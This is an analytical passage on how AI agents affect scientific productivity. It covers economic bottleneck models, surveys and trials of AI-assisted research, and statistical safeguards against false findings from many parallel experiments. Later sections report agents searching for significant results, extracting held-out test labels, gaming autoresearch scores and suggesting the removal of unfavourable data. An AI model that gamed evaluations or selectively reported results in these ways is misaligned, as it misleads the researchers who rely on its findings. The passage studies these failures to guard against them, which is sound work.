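Better tools achieve little if few people can use them. In a further model, Agrawal and colleagues divide scientists into those who are also expert in AI and "ordinary" ones who aren't. As AI improves, experts can use it for more tasks, and the same improvement raises productivity more when experts make up a larger share of scientists. In a laboratory of twenty with one expert, nobody can start using a new image-analysis tool until she is free, whereas with ten experts someone can start that week. A larger supply of experts also lowers the extra pay they can demand, so using AI becomes worthwhile on more tasks. The result is theoretical, and a laboratory can't use it to work out how many people to train.

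In a variant of the model, everyone has the same AI but different scientific skills. Productivity then depends on how evenly people spread across the tasks, as measured by the geometric mean of the number of people on each task. If 100 scientists divide equally among four tasks, the geometric mean is 25. If good design tools shift the same 100 people to a split of 40, 40, 15 and 5, it falls to about 19. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that materials science could end up with many designers and too few people to make the materials. They also cite a study by Cavalli of specialist laboratories that hired more biologists after AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, because someone had to validate and interpret its predictions.

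### Weak links

Other economists doubt that a fast stage can make up for a slow one. In "weak links" models, every task is essential and the scarcest one limits output. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Charles Jones applies it to research in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, partly because a person still has to decide which hypothesis to test.

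The usual formula for output *Y* from tasks *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on is

*Y* = (Σ *Yᵢ*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the tasks are weak links. As σ approaches 0, production works like an assembly line that moves at the speed of its slowest station. At σ = 1/2, the formula becomes *Y* = 1/(1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + …). This amounts to adding up the time each stage takes, as Amdahl's law does, so Amdahl's law is a weak-links model with σ = 1/2.

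The next table compares the models for a project whose four stages start out equally important. It leaves aside the ceilings on α and β.

| Stages made 10 times better | Multiplied stages | Amdahl's law (σ = 0.5) | Weak links (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Two | 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Three | 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| All four | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |

The columns differ largely because the models measure different things. Better questions and designs improve the quality of what gets tested in the lab, and those gains can multiply, whereas faster work only saves time, and those savings are added together. Someone estimating the effect of agents should therefore ask whether they make a stage better or only quicker. Co-Scientist's ranking of drugs belongs in the first column if it beats a specialist's, while agents that write analysis code overnight belong in the second.

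### How much a third of the economy adds

Jones uses weak links to put a limit on what AI could add to the whole economy. If machines performed a set of tasks with infinite productivity, and the amount of everything else stayed the same, output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

where *s* is the share of total output that paid for those tasks before. Labour receives about two thirds of output in the United States. If half of that goes to cognitive work, *s* is one third. With σ at one half, the exponent is 1 and the factor is 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. Automating all cognitive labour, infinitely well, would add 50%.

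The gain depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, prefer a value of 0.3, which lowers the gain to about 19% (they give 18%). At 0.75 it would be about 240%. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones assumes in the published version of his essay that cognitive labour is half of all inputs and still gets 19%. The formula gives the same figure for that share when σ is 0.2.

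The main evidence for a low σ comes from spending on computers. If people could easily substitute computing for other inputs, they should have spent a growing share of their money on it as its price fell. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones shows that information technology has stayed at a few per cent of the American economy even though computers are now everywhere. This is reasonable evidence about σ for the economy as a whole, but σ may be quite different in a chemistry laboratory.

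Jones's limit also assumes that nobody changes jobs. In slides from the Hoover Institution (2025), which apply weak links to the production of ideas, scientists move to the remaining tasks. If machines take over a share *b* of the tasks, the scientists' contribution rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *b*))^(1/(1−σ)). Suppose four people each handle one 25-day stage of a project, and agents take over two of the stages. The project falls from 100 days to 50. If the two people freed up help with the other stages, and two people can do a stage in half the time, it falls to 25. The project is then four times as fast, which matches the formula with σ = 1/2, while Amdahl's law alone gives a factor of two. Extra people can speed up checking and writing, but they don't shorten the wait for cells to grow.

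### Forty years of slow acceleration

Automation takes time, so Jones and Tonetti also simulate its course. In their model, ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and some of those tasks produce ideas. When they let automation continue at its historical pace, growth accelerates very slowly, although this loop could in principle make it explode. In an earlier draft, which is the version economists usually cite, output is 4% above its previous trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. Agrawal and colleagues describe these as the gains after 20 and 40 years. The March 2026 draft lowers the 2060 figure to 13%.

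Growth stays slow because people improve slowly at the tasks they keep. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of all tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, without any lasting rise in the growth rate. Even if machines did 95% of tasks infinitely well, output would rise only by a factor of about 3.6 if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.3, and by a factor of 20 if it were 0.5.

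The study calls for caution, partly because Jones and Tonetti estimated how fast tasks became automated by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a measurement they call "heroic." The slow result also comes from only one of their two simulations. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The model cannot be taken literally when it produces infinite incomes, but this result still shows how much depends on the pace of automation.

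These figures are for the output of an economy, and a research field can speed up much more. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist, models individual fields using the share of research tasks that AI does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. These correspond closely to *p*, *s* and σ. A laboratory can estimate the first two from its own records. The third is harder to estimate because the team would have to compare projects in which only one stage sped up.

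### A hundred times the effort

So far the calculations have assumed that twice as many experiments bring twice as much progress. Parallel researchers often duplicate one another's work, and economists allow for this with an exponent. In Jones and Tonetti's version,

new ideas per period = constant × *R*^λ × *Q*^φ

where *R* is research effort and *Q* is the stock of ideas. If λ is 1, there is no duplication. At an assumed value of 0.5, a hundred times the effort yields only ten times the ideas, because the square root of 100 is 10. At 0.8 it would yield about 40 times.

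Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1, so duplication does not contribute to the slow growth in their model. The 0.5 is an illustrative assumption, and a research manager can influence the real value. In the weak-to-strong study, agents without separate starting points soon converged on similar ideas, and at Meta seven extra GPUs added almost nothing until the workers shared their results. Agrawal and colleagues' equation has no exponent on the number of scientists, so it also implies that the hundredth agent is as useful as the first. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that agents at different institutions will need ways to coordinate to limit redundant work and keep projects diverse.

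Duplication would also reduce the speed-up in the 100-day project. The eight experiments in the example were all different and all worth doing, so four times the equipment cut the time they took from 40 days to ten. Suppose instead that the team is searching for something, and λ is 0.5. Four times the equipment then only doubles the rate of progress, so the search takes 20 days. The whole project, including checking, takes 54 days, a speed-up of just under 1.9.

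The other exponent, φ, describes whether earlier discoveries make the next one easier or harder. Agrawal and colleagues in effect set it to 1, so that twice the knowledge makes scientists twice as productive. Jones and Tonetti set it to −2, so that twice the knowledge leaves them a quarter as productive, because the easier ideas have already been found. They take that value from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found research productivity falling in one field after another. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* raises a related objection to the expectation that a "country of geniuses" made of AI agents would transform growth, which is that the world has already added a great many researchers. With φ at −2 and no duplication, a permanent hundredfold increase in effort would eventually make the stock of ideas about 4.6 times as large as it would otherwise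 have been (the cube root of 100).

The speedup for a single project can be estimated from λ alone, because one project is too small to use up its field's easy ideas. A funder deciding whether to pay for a million agents needs both exponents, because that many agents could use up those ideas.

### If AI widens each bottleneck in turn

Optimists accept most of this arithmetic but reject the assumption that the slow stages will stay slow. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) gives the optimists' reply, arguing that weak links hold back growth in Jones's model because they are tasks that only people can do. Once general-purpose robots can do physical work as well as a typical person, which the blogger expects around 2030,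 those limits disappear. New limits, such as the supply of energy, will replace them, but these won't depend on how fast people improve. The blogger therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario in Jones's talks.

The reply has a good point about the data, because Jones and Tonetti's sources end between 2017 and 2023, before agents could do much research. Nothing in Amdahl's law prevents *p* from rising. The forecast for robots is much less certain because it assumes that progress on cognitive tasks carries over to physical ones and that only ordinary engineering remains. In his May slides, Jones points to self-driving cars, whose development has taken more than 20 years since they first completed a desert race.

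The 100-day project shows what would have to happen for the optimists to be right. After the first round of changes, it takes 44 days, 40 of them for experiments, checking, and review and writing. If AI then halves the time for review and writing, the project takes 34 days. If better tools also halve the checking time and faster robots halve the experiment time, it takes 24 days and is 4.2 times as fast as the original. To make it ten times as fast as the original, the team would have to cut those 40 days to six. Improving only two of the three stages wouldn't be enough, because even the shortest takes ten days.

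But each day saved raises the speed-up more as the project gets shorter. Cutting ten days from the 44-day version raises the speed-up from 2.3 to 2.9, and cutting another ten raises it to 4.2. This is why Jones can expect decades of slow growth and still think growth could explode once machines take over the last weak links. In AI research the last weak link may be computing power, and in biology it is more likely to be the time that cells, animals and patients take to respond. If the cultures in the project's experiments need at least ten days, the project can never run more than ten times as fast as it did at the start, even if agents do everything else instantly and nobody has to check their work.

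## Measuring whether scientists produce more

The 100-day project assumed that agents make coding and analysis ten times faster and that people need ten days to check the results. Researchers have studied what happens in practice by surveying scientists, counting their papers and running randomised trials. Most of this evidence concerns people who used chatbots, coding assistants or older kinds of machine learning, so it applies only indirectly to hundreds of agents working at once.

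### Hours saved and hours spent checking

Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports that these scientists save just under seven hours a week on average by using AI, and put most of that time into more research. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. And 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

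These answers are consistent with AI helping scientists come up with hypotheses faster than they can test them, but a growing backlog doesn't mean more discoveries. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and used to come up with ten. If AI helps it come up with fifteen, the backlog grows by five a month and the number of results stays the same. The laboratory gains only if it can now choose ten better hypotheses to test. In an interview with Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Mihai Codreanu acknowledges that the survey didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

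Among the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. In the 100-day project, agents and parallel experiments saved 66 days, and checking took ten of those, or 15%. If checking took a quarter, the project would finish in about 51 days instead of 44, which is still almost twice as fast as without AI. Checking several hundred unattended experiments may well take a larger share of the saved time than checking a chatbot's answers.

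The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which Hall notes may have brought in too many frequent users of AI. Nearly half of the sample uses AI every day. Google also sells AI to scientists, which is a reason to be cautious about the seven-hour figure. This is less of a concern for the findings on backlogs and checking, which don't help sell the product.

### Speed and value

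The gain people report from AI depends heavily on what they are asked. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, of whom 200 were researchers, academics or doctoral students. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more their work was worth to themselves, their team or their leadership because of AI (value). The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording.

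Gains in speed and gains in value differ because people take on new tasks when those tasks become quicker to do. For example, a researcher who used to spend a 40-hour week on one analysis might finish it in 20 hours with AI, then spend the other 20 building interactive charts that would have taken 100 hours by hand. Her week's work would have taken 140 hours without AI, so she is 3.5 times as fast. But if the charts are worth only as much to the project as ten hours of her old work, the value of her week has risen from 40 of those hours to 50, or by a factor of 1.25. Parallel agents make this difference more important because they make it easy to run hundreds of experiments that nobody would otherwise have thought worth running.

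For OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 scientists who had joined a programme that offers academics free access to ChatGPT. OpenAI surveyed 251 of them, who estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI. The Chinese journalist 许 (2026) reports in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* that they estimated almost three times as long for coding, and that about 45% said the time spent checking and correcting answers limits the value of AI.

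| Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 637 scientists from online panels | Hours saved each week | Just under 7 |
| 251 scientists with free access to ChatGPT | Time the same work would have taken without AI | Nearly twice as long |
| 349 technical workers | Increase in speed | 3 times |
| The same 349 workers | Increase in the value of their work | 1.4 to 2 times |

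Someone who saves seven hours in a 40-hour week does work that would have taken 47 hours, so the answer in the top row amounts to a speed-up of about 1.2, far below the other estimates. The groups use AI differently, and half of METR's respondents regularly use Claude Code, a coding agent. But a gap this wide also suggests that people don't know how long their work would have taken without AI.

METR gives several reasons to doubt the higher figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those with strong views on AI were probably more likely to reply. Its own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew from METR's earlier research how badly people misjudge such gains. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had public work it could inspect, and METR is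 confident that both overstated their gains. It recommends surveying managers or productivity researchers instead of the workers themselves, and asking about value rather than speed. AI companies that survey their staff to estimate how much AI speeds up their own research have mostly asked about speed.

### What usage logs add

Companies can also use logs to see which tasks scientists bring to their models, without relying on anyone's memory. Google's team analysed 15 million interactions with Gemini, and Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions. In OpenAI's data, reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages about science.

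It is harder to tell from a log whether the help was good. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. A scientist may follow up because the answer was poor or because she is checking carefully. If she doesn't, the answer may have been right, or she may have checked it elsewhere or not at all.

A log becomes more informative when people also record what they did with each output. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes three teams who worked with AI assistants under time pressure. They logged 33 interactions, marked one output as accepted, and recorded no decision for 27. All three teams complained that the AI produced material faster than they could read and discuss it, and two reduced their use of the AI or switched it off at important moments. The exercise was small and had no comparison group,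 and some teams may have used outputs without logging the decision. But measuring output alone would not have shown that the teams had trouble keeping up, and any laboratory can keep a log like this.

### Papers per scientist

Publication records cover far more people than any survey. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, later accepted by *Nature*) analysed 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. It used a language model, trained to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts, to identify about 311,000 papers that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't, received 4.84 times more citations and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years sooner. Most of the period predates chatbots, so "AI" here usually means conventional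 machine learning, such as programs that classify images.

Scientists who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't in other ways that raise their output, a problem called self-selection. For example, a laboratory with a large grant can afford both a machine learning specialist and three more postdocs. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, still found that AI users produced more, and concluded that AI itself contributes to the difference. It may well do so, but this comparison can't account for a grant that arrived later.

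The way researchers identify users of AI can also make those users look more productive even when AI has no effect. Suppose every paper has a 0.75% chance of using AI, the overall share in this dataset, and anyone with at least one such paper counts as a user. A scientist with 30 papers then has a 20% chance of counting as a user, and one with three papers has a 2% chance. If half of all scientists have written 30 papers and half have written three, users will average 27 papers and non-users 15. Matching scientists on their early careers reduces this bias but probably doesn't remove it.

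Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, compared authors with their own earlier records to remove the effect of lasting differences between people. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three archives up to June 2024. To recognise AI-assisted writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choices with those in the originals. They dated each author's adoption of AI to the first paper that showed signs of AI use, then compared the change in that author's output with that of similar authors who hadn't adopted it.

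Output rose by 36% on the archive arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social sciences). The increase ranged from 24% for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries to 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. This pattern makes it more plausible that AI caused some of the increase, because a tool that makes it easier to write in English should help most where English is a second language.

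Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have proved this, however. They date a scientist's adoption of AI by a paper in which they detect it, so adoption tends to fall in a productive period. If a new grant leads an author to write five papers in a year instead of two, the researchers have more chances to detect AI, and the rise in output will then seem to result from adoption. They also examined only abstracts, and their method probably misses authors who heavily edit the AI's text.

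### Why a paper is a poor unit of knowledge

Even if AI did cause the increase, more papers don't necessarily mean more knowledge. Researchers can split one result across three papers, and a paper counts the same whether its conclusion is true or false. The A-Lab's disputed paper on new materials, for example, would add one to its laboratory's output even if its conclusions were wrong.

AI has also made polished writing less useful to readers for judging a paper's quality. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of writing by sentence and word length, and treated later publication in a journal or conference as a rough sign of quality. Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.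 Before AI, an author who could describe a method in precise and polished prose had usually taken some care over the work, but a language model can write such prose for weak research too.

A field can publish more papers without learning more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a field publishes 100 papers a year, of which 60 have a sound main finding. With AI it publishes 150, but only 40% are sound. It still produces 60 sound findings, while the number of unsound papers rises from 40 to 90. Someone who counts papers would report a 50% gain in productivity, although the field has learned nothing extra and its readers have more errors to sort through. Measuring the real percentages would require testing a random sample of findings, which none of these publication studies did.

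Citations measure attention, so they don't solve the problem. In Hao and colleagues' data, papers that use AI received almost twice as many citations a year as other papers, but an AI method can attract citations because it is fashionable or widely reusable, as well as because its results are right.

### Whether research is narrowing

A field also learns less if everyone studies the same few questions. Hao and colleagues mapped papers so that those on similar subjects lay close together, then measured how wide an area random batches of papers covered. Batches of papers that used AI covered a median of 4.63% less area than batches of other papers. The papers that used AI were concentrated in subjects with abundant data, and popularity or funding explained almost none of the difference.

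They conclude that AI shrinks the range of topics that science as a whole studies, but their comparison doesn't establish this. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and as a group they could cover a narrower range than other papers while still adding topics that nobody had studied. Science as a whole would narrow only if scientists left other questions to work on the ones AI papers cover.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked at whole fields instead. The researchers used the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 to measure the average overlap in vocabulary between two random papers. In mathematics and physics, this overlap hardly changed. Computing papers had been growing more alike at an almost steady rate since well before ChatGPT. In biomedicine, variety appeared to fall faster after 2022, but most of the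 apparent decline disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, such as those in standard passages about licences, data and contributors' roles.

This is good evidence against a sudden narrowing caused by language models, although an average over random pairs could miss a change within one specialty. It also shows that measuring science from text can mislead, since a change in publishers' templates looked like a change in what biologists study. In Google's survey, most scientists said that AI had broadened research agendas in their fields, but about half said that it encouraged safer projects in their own work.

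### Randomised trials with programmers

A randomised trial avoids self-selection because chance decides who gets the tool. The largest trials of AI at work have studied programmers, whose work resembles the coding and analysis in a research project. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (Alimena, 2026) reports that three field experiments gave some of 4,867 professional developers access to an AI coding assistant, and those with access completed about 26% more tasks on average. Less experienced developers gained more. Researchers have also used random assignment to test AI feedback on preprints.

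The experiments took place at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and tested an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Output varies so much between developers that even with this many people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6% to 46%. The researchers counted a task as complete when a developer submitted a set of changes to the code. This measure has the same weakness as counting papers, because a developer can split the same work into more submissions.

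METR's trial in early 2025 had only 16 developers, but it measured time directly. The developers were experienced and worked on large open-source projects they knew well. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, so their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points.

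The two results are compatible. A developer who knows a project thoroughly has less to gain from suggestions and may lose time correcting them, whereas a newcomer may learn from them. But both results concern tools that are now old, and the 19% slowdown is not a good estimate of what agents do in late 2026. The gap between the developers' perceived and measured speed is less dated, because it concerns people's ability to judge their own speed. In METR's 2026 survey, respondents estimated that their work in March 2025 was worth 1.3 times what it would have been without AI. Around that time, AI was slowing down the developers in the trial, though they believed it was helping them work faster.

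METR later repeated the trial with newer tools. Alimena reports that AI may now speed up this kind of work, but that selection effects and the difficulty of measuring work with agents prevented a reliable estimate. Selection effects arise again because developers choose which tasks to submit. A developer who expects a task to take an hour with AI and a day without it may not submit it, because she might have to do it by hand. The trial then loses the tasks on which AI helps most. Work with agents is hard to measure because a developer can start three of them on three tasks and answer emails while they run, which makes it unclear how many of her hours each task took. With several hundred parallel experiments, time per task means almost nothing, so a trial has to measure what a person or team achieves over weeks or months.

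Timing has a further weakness, which also affects well-run trials. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) points out that some of the time AI seems to save has only moved, from the person who does the work to whoever later finds the mistake. Its model describes a worker who checks AI drafts for errors. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, and suppose she believes that errors are *m* times rarer than they are. Compared with someone who checks for the right length of time, she saves κ × ln *m* minutes on each draft, but the additional errors she lets through cost κ × (*m* − 1) minutes on average. The net loss is

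κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

If κ is ten minutes and she thinks errors are three times rarer than they are, she saves 11 minutes and causes 20 minutes of damage. A trial that only timed her work would show that trusting the AI more had made her faster. To detect the loss, the people running the trial would have to check the finished work for errors and estimate the damage those errors cause.

### The materials study that MIT disowned

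The materials study that MIT disowned in May 2025 had seemed to be a large randomised trial of AI in a real laboratory. An economics student posted the paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, in November 2024. It described 1,018 scientists at a large American company, which had supposedly given them an AI tool for designing materials, one group after another in random order. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and their patent applications rose by 39%, followed by a 17% rise in new products. The paper also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the weakest third gained little.

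The study appeared to avoid most of the problems described above. The random order dealt with self-selection, and the figures for patents and products suggested that the additional materials were useful. The study also attributed the difference between strong and weak scientists to how well they judged which of the AI's suggestions to test. The prominent MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it, newspapers covered it, and other researchers cited it before any journal had accepted it.

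In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew materials research asked Acemoglu and Autor how the tool worked and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have made such gains. They couldn't answer and took the matter to MIT. After its review, MIT asked the archive where the student had posted the paper to remove it, but did not publish its findings, citing student privacy.

The paper's collapse means that nobody should use the 44% or the conclusion about judgement, including in models that took them as inputs, but it is not evidence that AI fails to help materials scientists. The statistics had looked sound to expert economists, and someone who knew the field exposed the problem by asking about the laboratory. A future trial could make such questions easy to answer by naming the laboratory, or by letting an independent auditor contact it and inspect the raw records.

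### The missing trial

The most important question for the proposal to augment researchers is whether teams working with parallel agents produce more findings that hold up when someone else tests them. None of the surveys, publication studies or developer trials above measured this. Measuring it would take a randomised trial in which some research teams work with parallel agents and others don't.

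Some studies contain part of this. Anthropic's weak-to-strong study used a hidden score to compare nine agents with two researchers, but it covered only one research problem, without random assignment or equal budgets. The drug tests for liver fibrosis measured a laboratory outcome, but for only five drugs. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) asked scientists to rate the novelty, feasibility and likely truth of hypotheses, some from the scientists' own papers and some from AI. Ratings like these can cover many fields cheaply, but they measure what experts believe, so they can't show where experts are wrong, which is the purpose of validation.

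In a full trial, each team could first list pairs of questions it considers equally difficult and important. A coin toss would then decide which question in each pair goes to researchers with agents. The researchers working on the other question should get equal funding for something else, such as an assistant or more instrument time, since otherwise the trial would partly measure the effect of a larger budget. An independent laboratory would test the claimed findings without knowing which ones came from agents. The trial would measure the number of validated findings per month of researchers' time, including time spent checking outputs and following false leads.

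The number of questions needed depends on how often research succeeds. Suppose a year's work on one question yields one validated finding on average, and findings arrive at random. The trial then needs about 80 questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase, or about 25 to have the same chance of detecting a doubling. Some questions will be much harder than others, which raises these numbers, but good pairing lowers them again.

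Such a trial would suit fields where validation takes weeks, like the design of proteins that bind to a target. In drug development, the agents would be obsolete long before the results arrived. Even in a fast field, teams would have to agree to work without agents on some questions where they expect agents to help, and to keep those questions in the trial. METR's follow-up suggests that this may be harder to arrange than the laboratory tests.

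## Limiting false findings when many experiments are run

Agents that run hundreds of experiments produce more true findings and more false ones. Researchers usually judge an experiment by its p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as a positive finding. If an agent tests 20 wrong ideas independently, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

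An agent can run 20 tests in seconds without anyone asking it to. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude Code data on the behaviour of 100 people and asking for interesting patterns. It compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest result, that people with more education had fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. If the data had ten variables, there would be 45 pairs, and even if none of the variables were related, at least one pair would have a p-value that low about 58% of the time.

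### What share of the findings is true

Suppose agents test 1,000 ideas, of which 5% are right. Each test has 80% power, meaning it detects a real effect four times in five, and gives a false positive for about 5% of wrong ideas. The 50 right ideas then give 40 true findings, and the 950 wrong ones give about 48 false findings. Even when every test is run correctly, the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported positive findings that are false, is 54%.

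Now suppose testing becomes so cheap that the team tries 10,000 ideas, including many it would once have rejected, and only 1% of the 10,000 are right. It gets 80 true findings and 495 false ones, so 14% of its positives are true. The team has twice as many true findings as before, but must check about seven positives to find each true one.

The share of positives that were true fell because a smaller proportion of the ideas were right. If 5% of the 10,000 had been right, 46% of the positives would still be true. It therefore helps to have someone who can reject bad ideas before they are tested. At an event described in Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026), researchers said that an automated discovery system had produced hypotheses that were statistically surprising but made little biological sense without expert context. If a specialist rejected half of the wrong ideas and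 none of the right ones, the share of positives that were true would rise from 14% to 24%.

Repeating the positives helps much more. If the team tests each of the 575 once more on new data, 64 of the true findings and about 25 of the false ones remain, which raises the share of positives that are true to 72%. This takes 575 more experiments, less than 6% of the original number. Testing those 89 a third time would raise the share to 98%, but the team would have lost about half of the correct ideas it started with.

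These methods assume that errors are due to chance, but the A-Lab's were not. Correcting for the number of tests also doesn't help when an agent chooses the wrong test. *Fisher-R1* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 425 hypothesis tests on real data, describes a case where GPT-5.4 spotted a few extreme outliers and fitted a straight line anyway. The outliers alone produced a highly significant association, and a rank-based test found none.

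### The best of many runs

Many computer experiments produce a score rather than a p-value, but picking the best score can also produce false findings. The formula used for the agent teams' results also applies when scores vary only by chance, so the best of 100 useless runs lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. On the autoresearch task, where the standard deviation between random seeds was about 0.0007, the best of 100 useless changes would seem to lower the loss by 0.0018, which is more than the 16-GPU run gained from tuning its optimiser.

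A loop that keeps every change that beats the best score so far will show progress even when none of the changes work. If the scores differ only by noise, the *n*th change sets a new record with probability 1/(*n* + 1), so 100 useless changes give about four "improvements" and 700 give about six. Karpathy's agent found 20 in 700, which is too many for luck alone, though a few may well have been lucky.

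Cerebras' *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* (2026) describes a loop that accepted any change with an equal or better score. The loop accepted 67% of one model's proposals and 17% of another's. The second model spent about two hours on rejected five-minute runs, which suggests it made roughly 30 proposals and had five accepted. Chance alone would produce about three acceptances. Both models independently arrived at the same change to the training schedule, which is better evidence that the search found something real.

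### How a held-out test set wears out

A held-out test set is data that researchers keep away from the agent and use only to score its work. The first score is unbiased, but if the agent sees it and adjusts its method, the method starts to fit both the problem and the particular data in the test set.

If an agent submits 100 sets of random guesses on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the best set will score about 54%. The agent can do better by reversing the answers in every set that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote of all 100, which scores about 60%. With 1,000 sets, the vote scores about 79%. On new questions it would score 50%, because the agent has learned nothing about the subject. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) notes that repeated use of the same data can lead to overfitting even when no single step looks unsound.

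Cynthia Dwork and co-authors proposed a remedy in *The reusable holdout* (2015). Analysts can access the test set only through a program, which scores each submitted method on both the training data and the test set. If the two scores are close, the program returns the training score, which the analyst already knew. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test score with random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the test set can no longer be used. Analysts can therefore test a great many methods as long as few of them overfit.

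The noise also makes it harder to extract labels one at a time, as Anthropic's agents did. But it hides small real gains, so the method needs a large test set. It also needs training data with trustworthy labels. A team without these can still reserve some data for a single final test.

### Whether agents search for significant results

Agents search for significant results if the request lets them choose how to analyse the data. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated a randomised trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any of its 2,000 participants. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study, and let the agents choose the outcome, the subgroup and the details of the statistical model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

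The trial had nine outcomes, each measured twice. If the 18 measurements were independent, picking the strongest would give a significant result by chance 60% of the time, which could explain Opus's results. Luna must have also searched among subgroups or statistical models. The analyses the agents chose were sound in themselves, since on new datasets with no effect they gave significant results only 4 to 6% of the time, as they should. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests, but the correction failed because they had decided which tests to count after seeing the data.

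The instructions invited this by requesting a compelling finding, although they also encouraged agents to discuss how exploratory it was. Real users have made worse requests. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps a company compare versions of its product on random groups of users. Some employees asked it whether any seven-day period gave a significant result, and in some sessions the agent suggested removing unfavourable days.

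Whether a coding agent refuses to search for significant results can depend on how the request is worded. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) describe an earlier experiment by Asher and colleagues in which agents rejected a direct request for significant results as misconduct, but carried out the same search when it was presented as a way of reporting uncertainty.

Balani and Panda's own experiment shows that asking for harsh criticism is not a safeguard either. They gave a model summaries of results with varying instructions, and an AI judge compared its 480 responses with the correct interpretation. When told to be as critical as possible, the model wrongly cast doubt on a real effect in 97% of responses, but it never did so with neutral instructions. A researcher who asks an agent to criticize a finding harshly will probably get a list of objections whether or not the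 finding is true.

Agents don't always report their results selectively. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two AI research projects in which people read all of the agents' committed code, along with the raw model calls, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents hide or misrepresent experiments, but they suggest that the 98% figure applies to a particular kind of request, not to agents in general.

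### Many agents, one dataset

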